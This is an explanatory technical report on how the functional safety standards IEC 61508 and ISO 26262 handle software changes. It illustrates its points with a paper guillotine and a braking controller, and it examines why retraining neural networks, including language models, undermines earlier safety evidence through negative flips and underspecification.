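# Certifying machine-learning components under functional safety standards when models are retrained

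## Functional safety and learned components

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Engineers in factories, process plants and car companies follow published standards for it, mainly IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under both, a developer settles on a design, shows through documented argument and evidence that it is safe enough, and assesses every later change before making it. Machine-learning models fit this process badly because retraining can change a model's behaviour without changing the program code, and much of the evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

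### Hazards, risk and safety functions

A motor-driven guillotine that cuts stacks of paper in a print shop can illustrate the basic terms of functional safety. The definitions come from IEC 61508, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's identical edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats most of them. The guillotine is the equipment under control. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving blade, and a hazardous event is one that may lead to harm, such as the blade coming down while the operator's hand is under it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so it does not require zero risk. What counts as tolerable depends on the context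 and the current state of the art.

IEC 61508 ranks the ways of reducing risk. The designer first makes the machine inherently safer, perhaps by narrowing an opening so that a hand does not fit. Guards and protective devices come next, and instructions for the user come last. Functional safety belongs to the second step and is provided by safety functions, each of which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives two examples of safety functions, the protective stop and the emergency stop. In a protective stop on a paper guillotine, a hand reaching into the opening breaks one of a row of light beams, and a small controller cuts the motor's power and applies a brake before the hand can reach the blade. This protective stop is separate from the controls that feed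 the paper and time the cuts, and it does nothing about other hazardous events, such as an electrical fire.

### Random and systematic failures

Egawa and Mariani also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the true one. A failure occurs when the unit stops doing what it should, or does something else.

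Random failures come from wear and physical damage to hardware. For example, the electrical contacts that cut power to the guillotine's motor may weld together after years of switching. Nobody can predict when a particular contact will fail, but the manufacturer has sold many thousands of them and can estimate a failure rate. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design or process, and only a change to that design or process removes it. Suppose a programmer assumed that the blade stops within 0.1 seconds when it actually takes 0.2. Every guillotine of that model has the fault, and replacing the controller with an identical one does not fix it.

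IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SILs) to grade how reliably a safety function must work. For a function needed more than once a year, as the protective stop surely is, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent in continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in about 114 to 1,140 years |
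| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A parallel scale covers safety functions that are needed less often, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve. It limits the probability of failure per demand to below one in ten at SIL 1 and below one in ten thousand at SIL 4. ISO 26262 has its own grades, ASIL A to ASIL D, which engineers derive from the severity of the harm, the driver's exposure to the situation and the chance of controlling it.

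The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain from light beam to brake. According to the scope of the draft third edition, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* from BSI, the British standards body, the standard does not assign a final SIL to one part of a safety function. Each part instead has a systematic capability, graded SC 1 to SC 4, which indicates the highest SIL for which the precautions against systematic faults in that part are adequate.

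### Why standards judge the development process

Software has no random failures, because a program does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, it produces the same output every time. If the guillotine's program fails, somebody specified, designed or coded it wrongly. The failure may look random to the operator because the conditions that expose the mistake occur irregularly, but the mistake was there from the start. If a stray particle flips a bit in the controller's memory, that is a hardware failure, even if the program then misbehaves. According to TR 5469, engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions were pure hardware, then shifted their attention to mistakes in design and development as software took over.

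This shift deprived them of their best kind of evidence, records of how earlier products performed. Records of thousands of earlier contacts help predict how reliably the next one will work, but records of earlier programs are much less informative about a new program, because each has its own mistakes. Testing cannot easily replace those records. Even the least demanding SIL 3 limit is one dangerous failure per ten million hours, which is over 1,100 years on a single machine.

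Functional safety standards cover how software is developed as well as what it does. IEC 61508-3 (IEC, 2010), the current software part of IEC 61508, specifies development techniques and grades them by the systematic capability the software needs. It also covers development tools, such as compilers and testing programs, and the organisation that later modifies the software. ISO says the process requirements in ISO 26262 serve to demonstrate an organisation's capability in functional safety. Both standards' process requirements rest on engineering judgement. Disciplined specification, review and testing plausibly leave fewer mistakes in the software, but following every technique for SIL 3 does not amount to measuring a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

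The assurance argument is the structured reasoning that links these different kinds of evidence to a safety claim. Together, the argument and the evidence form a safety case. For the guillotine, the top claim might be that the protective stop keeps the risk of hand injury tolerable. This claim rests on narrower claims that the blade stops in time even with a worn brake, that random hardware failures stay within the SIL 3 band, and that the software meets its specification. Stopping-time measurements support the first narrower claim, component failure data the second, and reviews and test records the third. Each item of evidence applies to a particular version of the machine, as does any certificate an assessor issues based on that evidence.

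### What a learned component consists of

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the light beams with a camera and a neural network that decides, for each image, whether a hand is near the blade. The network is a learned component because its behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Its architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections through which the image passes. Its parameters, often millions of them, are the numbers that determine how strongly each connection counts. Ordinary code carries out the arithmetic. The data, here images that people have labelled "hand" or "no hand", usually stay at the factory, but they shaped every parameter.

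Engineers can treat some parts of a machine-learning system as they would any software. TR 5469 gives the example of the C++ libraries underneath a neural network, which they can review against IEC 61508-3 in the usual way. The deep-learning model on top is harder, and the report's classification of AI technologies generally puts it in a more difficult class. Some learned components are easier to check. One example is a formula for the blade's stopping distance with two constants fitted to measurements. The physics is well understood, so an engineer can check whether the fitted curve makes sense. TR 5469 similarly states that developers can show that a model meets functional safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs to its outputs, and that this is hard otherwise. A model that detects hands in camera images has no such relationship to rely on.

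The network's failures are still systematic. With fixed parameters and repeatable arithmetic, it always gives the same answer for the same image. If it does not detect hands in blue gloves, the cause may be too few such images in the training data. The error is the low score it assigns to a gloved hand, and the failure occurs when the blade does not stop.

An engineer who finds the wrong stopping time in the conventional program can correct one constant and trace every part of the program that uses it. The network has no single parameter for blue gloves, so the developer collects images of gloves and trains it again. Retraining may change all the parameters at once, including those the network uses to recognize bare hands. There was also no pixel-level specification for the old network to violate. TR 5469 describes such functions as driven less by specification and more by data, and for this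 reason proposes extending the existing catalogue of measures against systematic failures.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and online learning

Retraining means any offline change to a model's learned parameters after its first approval. Offline changes are made in development, not on the machine in service, so the developer can test the result before deciding whether to release it. In a full retraining, the developer usually starts from fresh parameters and fits them to a new or enlarged dataset, so the parameters can end up quite different even if the architecture stays the same.

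Fine-tuning is a lighter form of retraining that starts from the existing parameters and adjusts them with further training, typically on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The print shop's supplier might fine-tune the hand detector on a few thousand images of gloves. Some methods adjust only certain layers, or add a small set of new parameters alongside the old ones. A small adjustment to the parameters can still change behaviour a lot, so knowing that a model was fine-tuned is not enough to decide how much testing the new version needs.

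Developers can also alter the parameters without training, for instance by rounding them to fewer digits so that the network runs on a cheaper chip. They intend to keep the behaviour the same, but borderline images may now fall on the other side of the threshold.

Online learning takes place while the model is in service. For example, the guillotine's camera might adjust its own parameters every night using the day's images, so two machines that left the factory identical would end up with different parameters. The developer then has no fixed version to test before use. The example classification in TR 5469 allows online learning only where the AI has no impact on a safety function, and limits the more consequential uses to offline learning.

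The same report warns that continuous improvement in general undermines the verification and validation behind a model's safety integrity, as the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. More data do not automatically help, because further examples of common situations can make a model worse at handling rare ones. A detector trained on ten thousand more images of bare hands and no more of gloved hands may get worse at detecting gloved hands while its average score rises.

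### The standards and their status in late 2026

IEC 61508 is a basic safety publication that committees use as the basis for standards in particular industries, and that developers use directly where their industry has none. Its requirements normally bind a company only when a law, a regulator or a customer's contract calls for them. The current second edition dates from 2010. IEC registered the final draft of the new Part 3, on software, on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. In mid-November the catalogue still listed the new edition as in development. The *Standards Development* page of The 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

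The changes that IEC (2026) lists for Part 1 include a clarification of how artificial intelligence falls within the scope. For Part 3, it lists new requirements on regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change, and a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. Both are directly relevant to retrained models.

Safety requirements for road vehicles are spread across several documents. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, but not the nominal performance of those systems. Its 2018 edition applies while ISO works on a third. A camera-based neural network that runs exactly as built but misses a pedestrian in fog has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448, published as an International Standard in 2022, covers such performance insufficiencies.

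ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adds the AI-specific part and concentrates on machine learning. Published in December 2024, it is a publicly available specification, a form that ISO uses to meet an urgent need before a full standard is ready. It is not purely advisory, since its contents list includes a clause of requirements for conformity (ISO, 2024). According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, ISO/PAS 8800 governs the AI system and the safety requirements that engineers allocate to it, while ISO 26262 still governs the complete vehicle function, the non-AI elements and any component of the AI system that is not itself a model. Work on a full International Standard has only just begun. ISO registered the parts on general requirements and definitions as new projects on 7 October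 2026.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, has the broadest scope but is the least binding. It covers AI inside a safety function (the guillotine's hand detector), ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment (light beams around a guillotine whose cutting a network controls) and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. The certification company Nemko points out that, as a technical report, it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. A developer who follows it therefore cannot claim conformity with it.

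According to BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the original proposal for the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, the existing cross-industry standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes adoption difficult for industry. The series should fill that gap. BSI reports that a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the functional safety standards, and DIN lists Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 gives examples of application, and ISO/IEC closed the ballot on its committee draft on 11 April 2026.

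The timing matters because the new IEC 61508 may depend on this series. In the draft that BSI released for comment, the standard applies by itself only to software that existing methods can fully assure. For the next class, where developers need additional methods, it applies together with the requirements of TS 22440. If the final text keeps that wording and is published before TS 22440, the manufacturer of the camera-equipped guillotine will have a new edition that allows some neural networks under conditions that ISO and IEC have not yet published.

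## How IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 control a software change

A manufacturer who changes the software in a safety function follows the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 until the third edition appears, or the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 if the software is in a car. Under both standards, the manufacturer can keep any evidence that the change does not affect, provided that someone first determines what the change affects.

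Even a very small change has to go through this process. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 of the third edition, lets a developer claim the target failure rate for a safety function after meeting all the requirements of the standard, including those on modification. A developer who changes one line of a SIL 3 program outside the procedure therefore loses the basis for the SIL 3 claim, even if the new line is better than the old one.

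### The modification procedure in IEC 61508

Two clauses of IEC 61508 govern changes. Clause 7.16 of Part 1 covers modification and retrofit of the whole safety-related system, and clause 7.8 of Part 3 covers software modification. The 61508 Association's checklists, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), list the evidence that an assessor should look for under the software clause.

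The organisation needs written modification procedures before it changes anything. Each change then begins with an authorised request that states the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. For the guillotine whose program assumed a stopping time of 0.1 seconds, the change is a new value of 0.2 seconds, the reason is the measurement that showed the old value was wrong, and the hazard is the moving blade.

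The next step is impact analysis. *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, by Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, reproduces the definition from Part 4 of the standard, which is determining what effect a change to one function or component will have on others, in the same system and in other systems. According to the association's checklists, the resulting document identifies the area of the software to change, the other areas affected, the documents that need updating, the life-cycle phases involved and the tests to run. It must also be traceable to the original request. Once the analysis has shown what the modification affects, somebody has to authorise it again.

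IEC 61508 does not explain how to carry out the analysis. Myklebust and colleagues see this as an advantage because the developer and assessor can agree on what each case needs, but they say it leaves companies new to the field unsure what to do. They report that inadequate analyses have kept some products from approval and delayed others by months or years. Their method starts from traceability records, which link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The team uses these records to find the affected code, manuals, tests and earlier hazard analyses, then assesses the risks of the change. It should also consider the risk of doing nothing, since machines in print shops keep running with the wrong stopping time while the guillotine's manufacturer studies the new one.

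If the analysis finds an effect on functional safety, the team returns to an "appropriate phase" of the software safety life cycle, which runs from safety requirements through architecture, design, coding and module testing to integration and validation. In practice the appropriate phase is the earliest one whose output changes, because each later phase builds on the one before. The team would return to coding to fix a typing error. If the safety requirements give a wrong stopping time, the team corrects the requirements and then works forward through every later phase that the correction affects.

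Before starting this work, the team writes a plan that names the staff and their required competence, specifies the modification in detail, and sets out the verification and the scope of revalidation. Verification checks the output of each phase against the requirements for that phase, while validation checks the finished system against its safety requirements. Validation tests must also show that the software does nothing unintended. If the software runs at many sites, the plan covers every installed copy.

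Finally, the team records the request, the impact analysis result, the version history, the affected documents and the new test results. According to the 61508 Association (2023), configuration management, or version control, covers data as well as software. The developer keeps master copies of both as long as the released software is in operation. For a learned component, these copies would include at least the parameter file.

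The required independence of the functional safety assessment depends on the SIL. SIL 1 requires only a person who did not do the work, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 a separate organisation. The draft of Part 1 (IEC, 1997) lists factors that favour the more independent option where there is a choice, including complexity, a novel design or technology, and a lack of experience with similar designs. A company's first neural network in a safety function would usually involve all three.

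### How much to repeat after a change

Part 3 also lists techniques for modification, in Table A.8, and rates each one at each SIL. "Highly recommended" (HR) comes close to a requirement: a developer who omits such a technique has to explain why in the safety planning and agree this with the assessor. "Recommended" (R) is weaker, and a dash means no recommendation for or against. These are the ratings in IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition of Part 3:

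| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Reverify changed software module | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Reverify affected software modules | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Revalidate complete system | – | R | HR | HR |
| Software configuration management | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Data recording and analysis | HR | HR | HR | HR |

A module is a separately testable piece of the program. An affected module keeps the same code, but a modification elsewhere changes its inputs or working conditions. At SIL 1, the IEC 61508 draft only recommends rechecking affected modules and makes no recommendation for or against revalidating the whole system. By SIL 3, it highly recommends every measure it lists.

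The 2010 edition keeps these six techniques and adds three, as the rows reproduced in TR 5469 show. Two of the additions concern traceability, forward from the software safety requirements to the modification plan and backward from the plan to the requirements. The third is regression validation, listed as item 4b, while revalidating the complete system is now item 4a. The letters mark alternatives, only one of which a developer has to satisfy, so regression validation can take the place of full revalidation. The 1997 draft gave no alternative to full revalidation.

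Regression validation takes less work when the developer uses the impact analysis to select the tests, but if the analysis overlooks an affected module, the developer also leaves out the tests that would have exposed the fault. Full revalidation is less vulnerable to this mistake. Under the association's checklists, the modification process should include both revalidation of the complete system and regression testing, so a developer who relies on item 4b alone should expect questions.

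The SIL also affects how strict the repeated tests need to be. Part 3 has an informal scale of rigour, which The 61508 Association reproduces. At the lowest level, R1, tests have few or no objective acceptance criteria and rely on the tester's judgement. R2 requires objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a measured share of the code that the tests must execute. R3 requires systematic reasoning, for example a formal proof. The suggested level is R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available for SIL 4. Reverification after a change can count as R2 if the developer sets quantifiable targets for it.

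### Change management in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 deals with changes in Part 8, on supporting processes. Every change request has a unique identifier, a date, a reason, an exact description and a reference to the version it would change. The impact analysis then covers the type of request (for instance, error correction or enhancement), the documents and software to change, and the potential effect on functional safety. It also covers the other companies involved, since a supplier may write the braking software that a carmaker integrates. Authorised people accept, reject or postpone the request.

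Part 8 has no counterpart to Table A.8. Instead, the verification plan must include a regression strategy that specifies how the developer will repeat verification after a change, fully or in part. The developer therefore plans and justifies the choice between items 4a and 4b in IEC 61508 for each product.

Configuration management under Part 8 requires the developer to be able to identify and reproduce each work product, and the general conditions under which it was created, at any time. For ordinary software, this means keeping the source code, the compiler version and the build settings. For a trained network, it would also mean keeping the training data, the training program and its settings, and the random numbers that set the starting parameters. Even with all of these, a second training run on parallel hardware may give slightly different parameters, because the order of additions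 can vary and rounding depends on that order. The developer can preserve the network by archiving the parameter file, but this does not preserve the conditions under which the network was created.

The two standards also use different terms. In the ISO 26262 definitions that Myklebust and colleagues compare, a "change" takes place during the life of an item (a system that provides a function at vehicle level), while a "modification" creates a new item from an existing one. Retraining a pedestrian detector for cars already on sale would be a change, and adapting it for a new truck would be a modification. IEC 61508 uses "modification" for both.

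### A changed threshold in a braking controller

An example with invented numbers shows how the procedure limits the work of changing an anti-lock braking controller. The controller releases brake pressure at a wheel when its slip exceeds 20%. Slip is the difference between the car's speed and the tyre's surface speed, divided by the car's speed. At a car speed of 20 metres per second, a tyre speed of 16 gives a slip of 20%. Tests on wet asphalt show wheels coming too close to locking, so the engineers propose lowering the threshold to 15%, which corresponds to a tyre speed of 17 metres per second at the same car speed.

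Suppose the program has 40 modules. A search for the threshold's name finds two that read it. One decides when to release pressure, and the other reports a fault if slip stays above the threshold too long without a release. The valve driver does not read the threshold, but it will receive release commands earlier and perhaps more often, so the engineers mark it as affected too. The modules that measure wheel speed, calculate slip and switch on the warning lamp need no new tests of their own.

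The engineers can also identify which decisions will change. Neither version releases pressure at 15% slip or below, and both release it above 20%, so the decision changes only for readings above 15% and up to 20%. If 14 of the 600 module tests use slip values in that range, the engineers change their expected results from "hold" to "release". The other 586 should give the same results as before, and a different result in any of them points to a mistake in the program or the analysis.

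Repeating every old test without impact analysis can miss errors. Suppose the old tests checked the threshold at 19% and 21% slip, and an engineer changing it to 15% types 18% by mistake. The controller releases pressure in both tests, as it would with the correct value, so the tests pass. Only new tests on either side of 15% expose the error. Full revalidation therefore also depends on impact analysis, because someone has to decide which tests no longer check the right values.

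The range applies to only one decision within a stop. Releasing brake pressure earlier changes the wheel's speed, which changes the next slip reading and every decision after that. On gravel or loose snow, a nearly locked wheel pushes up a wedge of material that helps slow the car, so the lower threshold could lengthen the stopping distance. The request should list this hazard as well as the loss of steering that prompted the change. The engineers then repeat the vehicle tests on wet asphalt, ice, snow and gravel, but can reuse their existing evidence for the parking brake and the warning lamp.

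How far back the project must go depends on where the threshold is specified. If the safety requirements specify 20%, the engineers revise the requirements. If the requirements only say that the wheels must not lock, the threshold is a design choice and the requirements don't change. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* gives an example of a requirement that leaves room for adjustment, in which the low alarm of a gas detector is set at a maximum of 20% of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration of gas in air that can burn. A plant could lower the alarm from 20% to 15% without changing the requirement, but would have to change it to raise the alarm to 25%.

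### Can model weights count as calibration data?

The slip threshold is a number that engineers can change without changing the code that reads it. The parameters of a neural network, called weights, are also numbers of this kind. If the rules for such numbers also suited weights, retraining would be a routine adjustment.

Annex C of ISO 26262-6, the software part, distinguishes configuration data from calibration data. Configuration data determine what goes into the program when the developer builds it, for example whether to include the code for a trailer. Calibration data supply parameter values after the build and contain no executable code. The developer specifies the valid values of calibration data, their units and how they depend on one another, then verifies the chosen values. Plausibility checks, duplicate storage and error-detecting codes guard against unintended changes to calibration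 data.

The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 Part 3 also requires developers to verify that modifiable parameters are protected against undefined starting values, unreasonable values, unauthorised changes and corruption. Lundteigen gives matching examples from software safety requirements, such as password protection and a log of configuration changes.

Many of these controls also work for model weights. A developer can give the weight file a version number, restrict who may replace it and store a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. The controller recalculates the checksum at start-up and does not run if the result differs. This detects a corrupted file or an unapproved replacement, whether the file holds one threshold or ten million weights.

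Checking the values themselves is difficult when they are neural network weights. An engineer can say that a slip threshold should lie between 10% and 25%, and can explain why 60% would be dangerous. Nobody can do the same for one weight among millions, because its effect depends on the others. A range check would catch an absurdly large weight, but it would accept all the weights of a badly trained network. The checksum would also match, because the file is exactly the one the developer released.

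Calibration is convenient largely because a developer can approve a range once and then adjust values within it. With three parameters, testing every combination of their highest and lowest values takes 2³ = 8 runs. With a million weights, it would take 2 to the power of a million runs, a number with about 301,000 digits. The developer needs evidence only for the one set of weights that the product will use, but each retraining produces a new set that needs its own evidence.

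Some parameters of a machine-learning system behave like calibration data. For example, the guillotine's hand detector may give each image a score from 0 to 1 and stop the blade when the score is above 0.5. Lowering this limit to 0.4 changes the outcome only for images that score between the two values, and the developer can find them in the stored results of earlier tests. The two fitted constants in the stopping-distance formula are also good candidates for treatment as calibration data. Calibration rules are suitable for storing the detector's weights, controlling their versions and protecting them against corruption, but they do not justify treating a new set of weights as a minor adjustment to a function that the developer has already verified.

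### Older entries on artificial intelligence and the new edition

The 1997 draft of IEC 61508 Part 3 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" among its techniques for software architecture. It makes no recommendation for or against either at SIL 1 and rates both "not recommended" (NR) at SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer can still use a technique rated NR after recording the rationale in the safety planning. The 2010 edition still lists both, and TR 5469 reports that IEC is reviewing them for a future edition.

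Both entries are narrower than their names suggest. The first concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, so it does not directly cover a network that looks for hands in images. The second originally concerned systems that move their functions to the remaining hardware after a failure. TR 5469 extends it to online learning by an individual robot, which it contrasts with regular updates made through a managed process. On that reading, a guillotine that learned from its own images every night would be dynamically reconfiguring itself, while a manufacturer that retrained the network in its laboratory and released the result would be modifying software under clause 7.8.

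The drafts of the third edition replace this approach with the classes of software technology described in the previous section. The IEC draft excludes software in the third and hardest class, although developers can still apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. The draft also adds levels of independence for verification and validation, so the people who retest a changed product may need some independence, as those who assess it do.

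The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 Part 3 keeps clause 7.8 on software modification alongside the planned requirements on regression testing. A mandatory annex covers confidence in offline support tools, which developers use to produce or check software but do not install in the product. Programs that train neural networks are plausibly such tools. If so, a manufacturer that retrains a model on new data with a newer version of its training program has to analyse both the data change and the tool change.

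### Why engineers can trace a conventional change

All these procedures assume that engineers can trace and bound the effects of a change. Myklebust and colleagues call traceability information and relevant documentation the most important prerequisites for an impact analysis, and warn that the work becomes extremely difficult and costly without them. The braking engineers could leave 37 modules alone because they knew which modules read the threshold, which received the results, and what each was supposed to do.

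Developers have to design conventional software to have this property. Otherwise, a faulty module can overwrite another module's memory, or take so much processor time that another misses its deadline, and a search for a parameter's name would reveal neither problem. The 1997 draft highly recommends fully defined interfaces between modules at every SIL and, from SIL 2 upward, hiding each module's internal data from the others. The 2025 draft of Part 3 has an annex on keeping software elements on one computer from interfering with each other, in memory and in time. When engineers later change the program, these boundaries give them grounds to believe that the change affects only the parts identified in their analysis, but training does not build such boundaries into a neural network.

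## What retraining changes in a model's behaviour

Unlike the braking controller, a neural network has no separate modules that engineers can exempt from new tests. The network uses nearly all its weights to process nearly every image, so a weight that helps it recognise a blue glove also affects its score for a bare hand. New training data can therefore change answers that nobody meant to change, and so can repeating the training with different random numbers. Researchers have measured these side effects in image classifiers and language models and developed training methods that reduce them, though usually not to zero.

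### Why a change in the data spreads

A detector with only three weights can show the problem. Suppose it measures three features of an image on a scale from 0 to 1: finger shape, skin colour and blue colour. It multiplies them by weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, adds the results, and stops the blade if the total is above 1. A bare hand (1, 1, 0) scores 1.4 and a blue glove (1, 0, 1) scores 1.2, so the blade stops for both. It also stops unnecessarily for a blue card with a fringed edge that looks a little like fingers (0.8, 0, 1), which scores 1.08.

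The developer trains the detector further on the card, with the label "no hand". The usual training method, gradient descent, lowers each weight in proportion to the value of its feature in that image. A step of 0.2 lowers the finger-shape weight from 0.6 to 0.44 and the blue weight from 0.6 to 0.4. The card now scores about 0.75 and no longer stops the blade, while the bare hand scores 1.24 and still does. But the blue glove's score has dropped to 0.84, which is also too low to stop the blade, so the retraining has introduced a hazard.

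An engineer could have predicted this on paper, because the model has only three weights and the card and the glove share two features. A real network has millions of weights and learns its own features, few of which correspond to anything with a name. The result also depends on the rest of the data, since images of gloves in the same training run would have pushed the two weights back up.

Adding training data to mitigate one risk also affects the existing mitigations for other risks, which TR 5469 describes as the non-separability of particular system behaviour. In conventional software, engineers assign one or more mitigations to each risk and usually design them not to interfere with each other, so they can verify each one separately. Training data can also serve as a mitigation, but their influence on the model is uncertain and developers cannot test it separately for each risk. For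 example, a guillotine manufacturer might have added images of gloves, dim light and dirty lenses to address three different risks. If it then adds images of tattooed hands, it can no longer assume that the first three additions still work.

The effects of retraining are also hard to trace because the model has no specification. According to TR 5469, the selection of training data and the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors during training) take the place of one. The information a specification would state is only implicit in the data, so developers cannot trace one aspect of behaviour to one requirement. A developer who adds 2,000 images to a set of 100,000 can list the new files, but the list does not show which decisions should change and which should not. TR 5469 adds that even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour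 for each risk.

### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the manufacturer tests both versions of a hand detector on the same 10,000 images, and the number of errors falls from 500 to 400 because the new version corrects 250 of the old errors but makes 150 new ones.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
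|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The developer can't calculate the 150 negative flips from the two error totals, which would be the same if the new model had corrected 100 errors and introduced none, or corrected all 500 and introduced 400. To count negative flips, the developer has to compare the two versions' results image by image, so it needs to keep either the old model or its individual results.

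The totals also weight all errors equally. If the 250 corrected errors were false stops and the 150 new ones were missed hands, the retrained version would be more dangerous despite being more accurate. TR 5469 states that better accuracy is generally not enough to ensure the required safety properties, and that reducing performance to a metric can obscure safety issues.

Published rates of negative flips are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), an early study of image classifiers at Amazon, divides by all cases, which gives 1.5% in this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 1.6%. The two figures are close only because the old detector was right 95% of the time. For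 a model that was right 40% of the time, the second would be two and a half times the first. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides by the new model's errors. That gives 150 out of 400, so 37.5% of those errors would not have happened without the update.

Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with the rate expected if the old and new models' errors were unrelated. For the new detector, the expected rate would be 0.95 × 0.04 = 3.8%, or 380 images. The actual number, 150, is about 39% of that.

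Even a complete count of new errors after retraining can miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a model still classifies an image correctly but can now misclassify it after a small alteration.

### Random seeds and underspecification

Negative flips occur even when the developer makes no deliberate change. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same architecture, trained on the same ImageNet photographs but from different starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the validation images, but the two differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would produce negative flips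 on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other data. The researchers trained a network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The effect persisted in 30 fine-tuned copies of a larger network pretrained on far more data. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary images but 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast.

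The researchers found something similar in a medical system designed for real use. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random initialisation for fine-tuning. For two of the models, the researchers compared the predicted probability of disease with how often patients had it. The two models' results were nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data and clearly different for a fifth type absent from that data. The fifth camera's sample was small (287 images), but the models' accuracy varied more on it than chance would easily explain.

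Retraining a safety function weakens the evidence from its experience in service, because the new version may behave differently on inputs that the tests don't cover. Suppose a hand detector coped well with scratched lenses, although neither the training data nor the tests included them. Its years of safe operation would then be partly due to a lucky random seed, and the retrained version might pass all the same tests but fail when a lens is scratched. Reusing the old seed does not help much, because once the dataset changes, the same random numbers select different images at each training step.

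### Regressions between versions of language models

Most of the recent measurements come from language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) recounts an early example, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. A new version often involves more than retraining on new data, since the developer may also change the model's size or architecture. The figures below may therefore overstate the effect of light fine-tuning.

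Sheng and Lu tested five updates of small models whose weights are public. The table shows their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
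| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

The rates on MMLU-Pro are so high partly because the models had to answer without working anything out. The old versions were right on fewer than half of the questions, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The old model had low confidence in most of the lost answers, which is consistent with guessing. Guessing doesn't explain all of the losses, however, because this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming.

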